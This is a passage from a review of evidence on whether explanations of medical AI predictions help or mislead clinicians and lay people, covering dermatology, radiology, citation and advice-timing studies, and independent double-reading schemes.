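*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) adds that people find it hard not to read explanations as causal. Suppose a model predicts that a patient is likely to die and highlights a drug the patient takes. The drug may be harmless and matter to the prediction only because the sickest patients receive it. A doctor who distrusts the drug may trust the model too much, while one who knows the drug is safe may dismiss a sound prediction. The paper recommends basing trust on validation, which compares predictions with real outcomes, and on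 impact studies, which test whether using the model improves decisions.

Impact studies are necessary because a good model does not guarantee good decisions, as with the cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen. An impact study could also compare a system with and without explanations to detect the white-box paradox before hospitals adopt the system. Such studies are rare, and Ud Din and colleagues found only four that evaluated explanations in real or nearly real clinical work. In one, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with activation maps and did not change their diagnoses.

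### Average accuracy and the individual case

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that even rigorous validation cannot by itself prevent a loss of control over AI, and that explanations help prevent it. Validation also leaves a practical difficulty, because it measures accuracy over many patients while a doctor has to decide about one. Hatherley and colleagues discuss this as the "reconciliation" problem, in which doctors who do not know the reasons for an output have no rational way to settle a disagreement with it.

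Average accuracy does provide some guidance. Suppose each case has two possible answers, and tests show that an AI is right in 90% of cases and a doctor in 80%, with independent errors. In 100 cases they will disagree 26 times, with the AI right in 18 and the doctor right in 8. The doctor has good reason to follow the AI in every disagreement, which gives 90 correct answers. But the doctor cannot tell from the test results in which 8 disagreements the AI is wrong.

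An explanation could help if it were less convincing when the AI is wrong. Suppose the doctor rejects the advice whenever its explanation seems implausible, and this happens in 4 of the 8 cases where the AI is wrong and 2 of the 18 where it is right. The doctor saves 4 correct answers and loses 2, so the total rises to 92. If instead half the explanations in each group seem implausible, the doctor saves 4 correct answers but loses 9, and the total falls to 85. Explanations therefore help only doctors who can tell good ones from bad, and the ECG readers in Cabitza's experiment could not.

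A confidence score can also give information about the individual case, and researchers can validate such scores. If the scores are well calibrated, the system is right in about 95% of the cases to which it assigns 95% confidence. Fregosi reports that in an experiment by the Milan group, well-calibrated scores improved accuracy and reduced automation bias, while high scores on wrong answers led people to follow those answers.

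## What decides between the views: expertise, timing and telling right advice from wrong

People who know more about a subject should be better at spotting a bad explanation, so the effect of explanations may depend on who reads them. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

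### Lay people and physicians judging skin conditions

The lay people decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right on ten and wrong on two. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of support. The table shows how much each kind changed accuracy, in percentage points, compared with unaided judgement.

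| Support | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Activation map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Wrong advice did harm even without an explanation, but the written explanations significantly increased the loss, by 6.5 points (p = .035). Because participants were randomly assigned to the different kinds of support, this is good evidence for the white-box paradox among lay people.

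The AI was right five times as often as it was wrong, and in those cases the written explanations added 4.8 points to accuracy. On these figures, the explanations would produce more correct answers than the prediction alone whenever the AI was right in more than about 58% of cases, if people reacted to a less accurate system in the same way. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four kinds of support.

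One program made the diagnoses, and OpenAI's GPT-4V wrote explanations for them, including the wrong diagnoses. In one case, the diagnostic program mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V noted in its explanation that the mole's two halves did not match, a standard warning sign. The explanations rarely contained invented features, but they often included warning signs that were unclear or only partly present. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have made its tone more confident.

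The physicians had a harder task, typing up to three diagnoses for each photograph in cases that covered 34 skin conditions. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the written explanation by 17.7. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best without an explanation, but the difference was not significant (p = .268). The written explanations made physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without AI.

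Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, with or without explanations. Xu told Columbia DBMI that experts can check an explanation against what they know, whereas for less experienced users it may become part of the evidence. However, the physicians started out right in about one case in nine, so they had few correct diagnoses to lose, while the lay people started at 69.7%. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would show no loss of accuracy.

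A fairer comparison is with 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. A significantly larger share of the students (p = .037) were also "deferential", which Xu and colleagues define as being right only when the AI was right. But people who don't know the answer can also meet this definition. Each physician saw two or three wrong predictions on average. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 75% chance of getting all of those cases wrong. The comparison suggests that expertise offers some protection, but it doesn't show how much of that protection comes from resisting bad advice.

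### Specialists reading explanations

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer benefit for experts. In the study, 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of experience each assessed 20 cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those given the plain diagnosis (p = .040).

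In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with the plain diagnosis. This comparison does not support the paper's conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify the AI's errors. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made its own diagnoses more accurate (80% against 75%). The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but it was not significant in the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong.

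The experiment still gives some evidence that detailed reasoning does not necessarily make wrong advice more persuasive to specialists. But each of the two formats had only four or five wrong diagnoses, and the "plain" diagnoses often included a few reasons too.

The list of five diagnoses did worst on this measure. When its first entry was wrong, radiologists followed it in 63% to 80% of cases. Hatherley and colleagues had suggested showing several recommendations to limit over-reliance, but this list did not limit it. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can look complete and discourage doctors from considering anything else.

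*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* also found that explanations helped specialists. The 76 dermatologists' balanced accuracy, which weights cases with and without melanoma equally, was 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations (p = .013). Accuracy rose for 34 of them and fell for 20.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Specialists were more vulnerable to wrong advice in an experiment where the AI cited its sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied 46 physicians in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years of post-residency experience. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions and then saw the answer from CORA, a language-model system that searches guidelines and a textbook and cites passages from them. The physicians rated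 whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then revise their own.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. Overall, relative self-reliance (RSR) was 64.6% and relative AI reliance (RAIR) was 64.3%, but both varied greatly with how the physicians had rated the citations.

| Starting position | Measure | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
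|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Switched to the right answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | Kept the right answer (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when no citation seemed to support it. Physicians changed their minds more often in both directions when the advice had apparent support, but they were worse at telling right advice from wrong. As a rough measure, the share of right advice they adopted exceeded the share of wrong advice they adopted by 12 points with apparent support and 26 points without it.

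It was still reasonable for physicians to take the citations into account. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when at least two of the physicians found a supporting citation and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But convincing citations misled physicians when CORA's answer was wrong.

The experiment does not show that the citations caused physicians to change their minds, because Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign the level of support. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already inclined to accept it may have judged the passages more generously. The wrong answers with convincing citations may also have been more plausible in themselves. No group saw the answers without citations, and the RSR figures are based on 48 decisions.

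Citations also differ from the explanations in Cabitza's experiments because a cited passage is evidence for an answer, not an account of how the system reached it. The result therefore applies to the white-box paradox only by analogy, but it is more directly relevant to the proposal to give people reasons they can check. According to the cost-benefit account that Vasconcelos and colleagues tested with mazes, making checking easier should reduce over-reliance. CORA highlighted the relevant sentences in its passages, and the physicians had to assess every passage. Chanda and colleagues suggest that physicians could not reliably distinguish a passage about the right disease or drug from one that established the answer.

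### Seeing the advice before or after judging

Studies seem to conflict on whether doctors should see the AI's advice before making their own diagnosis. In *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, Cabitza's group found that doctors were more accurate overall when they saw the advice first. Xu and colleagues conclude that seeing it first led to worse results when the AI was wrong, and they recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the advice.

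Both findings can hold because the first covers all cases and the second covers only those where the AI's advice is wrong. Suppose AI-first doctors are right in 95% of the cases where the AI is right and 30% of those where it is wrong, while human-first doctors are right in 85% and 50%. If the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, AI-first doctors make 82 correct diagnoses (76 + 6) and human-first doctors make 78 (68 + 10). If the AI is right in 60, AI-first doctors make 69 (57 + 12) and human-first doctors make 71 (51 + 20).

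The results of Xu and colleagues are compatible with this account. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders for lay people (p = .650) or physicians (p = .572). With ten right predictions for every two wrong ones, a one-point gain on right advice would cancel a five-point loss on wrong advice.

Xu and colleagues have fairly weak evidence that people defer more when they see the AI's advice first. The share of deferential lay people was 8.4 percentage points higher on average, which was not significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 percentage points, with written explanations. Xu and colleagues hid the AI's output before AI-first participants made their final decision, whereas Cabitza's AI-first doctors could still see it.

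*Five Degrees of Separation* (2025), by Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, reports that AI-first work was more accurate than human-first work for both knee scans (84% against 77%) and ECGs (82% against 66%). This does not settle the matter, because the number of cases and the accuracy of the simulated AI match those in the 2023 paper, so it is probably a new analysis of the same experiments, not a replication. The paper also does not report AI-first accuracy separately for right and wrong advice.

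The AI-first readers of the ECGs did more than copy the AI. They diagnosed 82% correctly, an average of 16.4 out of 20, while the AI was right on only 14, so they must have been right on at least 2.4 of the other six (40%) on average. The human-first readers averaged 13.2 correct diagnoses, fewer than if they had copied the AI every time, so they must have rejected some correct advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when physicians received them before forming a hypothesis but had little effect afterwards.

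### Keeping the two judgements separate

Another option is never to show the doctor the advice. In what Cabitza and colleagues call "displacement", a doctor makes a diagnosis, and the case is closed if the AI agrees. If it disagrees, a second doctor makes the final diagnosis without seeing either answer. Neither doctor sees any advice, so an explanation cannot make wrong advice more persuasive.

If the doctors and the AI make independent errors and each case has two possible answers, the expected accuracy is:

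**doctor's accuracy × AI's accuracy + doctor's accuracy × chance that the first doctor and the AI disagree**

The first term covers cases where the first doctor and the AI are both right, and the second covers disagreements that the second doctor resolves correctly. For the knee scans, where doctors were right 76% of the time and the AI 80%, the two terms add up to 87%.

Cabitza and colleagues simulated displacement by combining diagnoses that doctors had already made. Displacement reached 87% accuracy for knee scans, 89% for spinal X-rays and 85% for endoscopy videos, the best result in each case. For ECGs it reached only 63%, because the doctors' unaided accuracy was 54% and the second doctor was often wrong too.

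The advantage over AI-first work is less certain than it looks. Only the knee-scan and ECG experiments included AI-first work, and each method did better in one of them. The narrow margins of error for displacement also reflect the number of simulated runs, not the number of doctors. Displacement also requires extra work. The first doctor and the AI disagreed on 32% of the knee scans, so 100 scans would need about 132 readings.

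*Process over Skill* (Cabitza, 2026) compared nine versions of displacement, each a way of combining separate judgements from 16 radiologists and a simulated AI. The best version reached 97% balanced accuracy among strong readers and 92% among weak ones, although strong readers gained little and sometimes did worse. Because the judgements were made separately, the experiment does not show whether advice should come before or after a doctor's own diagnosis. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found that combining independent human and AI judgements was more accurate than using AI as an adviser.

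### Following advice more often without following it better

The experiment on used-car prices in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows that explanations can increase accuracy without helping people recognise errors. Its 240 participants, none of them professional car dealers or appraisers, judged whether each asking price was reasonable. The AI gave an overall verdict based on photographs and technical specifications, and was right on 75% of the cars. Some participants also saw explanations, some saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the specifications, and some saw both the explanations and the separate verdicts.

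Accuracy was 61.8% among participants who saw only the overall verdict and 66.9% among those who saw everything. The paper calls this an increase in appropriate reliance, which in this experiment is the same as accuracy. The extra information led people to follow right advice more often (77.4% versus 67.8%) but to override wrong advice less often (35.4% versus 43.8%).

Most of the gain came from people following the AI more often. The gap between following right advice and following wrong advice rose only from 11.6 to 12.8 points. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the extra agreement raised accuracy by about five points (0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 8.4). If the AI had been right only half the time, the same changes would have raised accuracy by 0.6 points.

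Explanations made people significantly more likely to follow right advice (p = .007) but did not significantly change how often they overrode wrong advice. The effect of explanations did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, so they did not clearly help people tell the two apart. The separate verdicts made people significantly more likely to follow both right and wrong advice.

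When the two verdicts agreed, people who could see them overrode wrong advice 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who could not. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. Agreement was not a sign of correctness, because the experimenters had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed. The paper suggests that people mistook agreement for independent confirmation, although the same model had produced both verdicts.

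Participants never learned whether they had been right, so they could not discover that agreement was uninformative. The explanations described the AI's reasoning but gave no new evidence about the car, so people could not use them to verify the answer, as they could with the highlighted maze paths.
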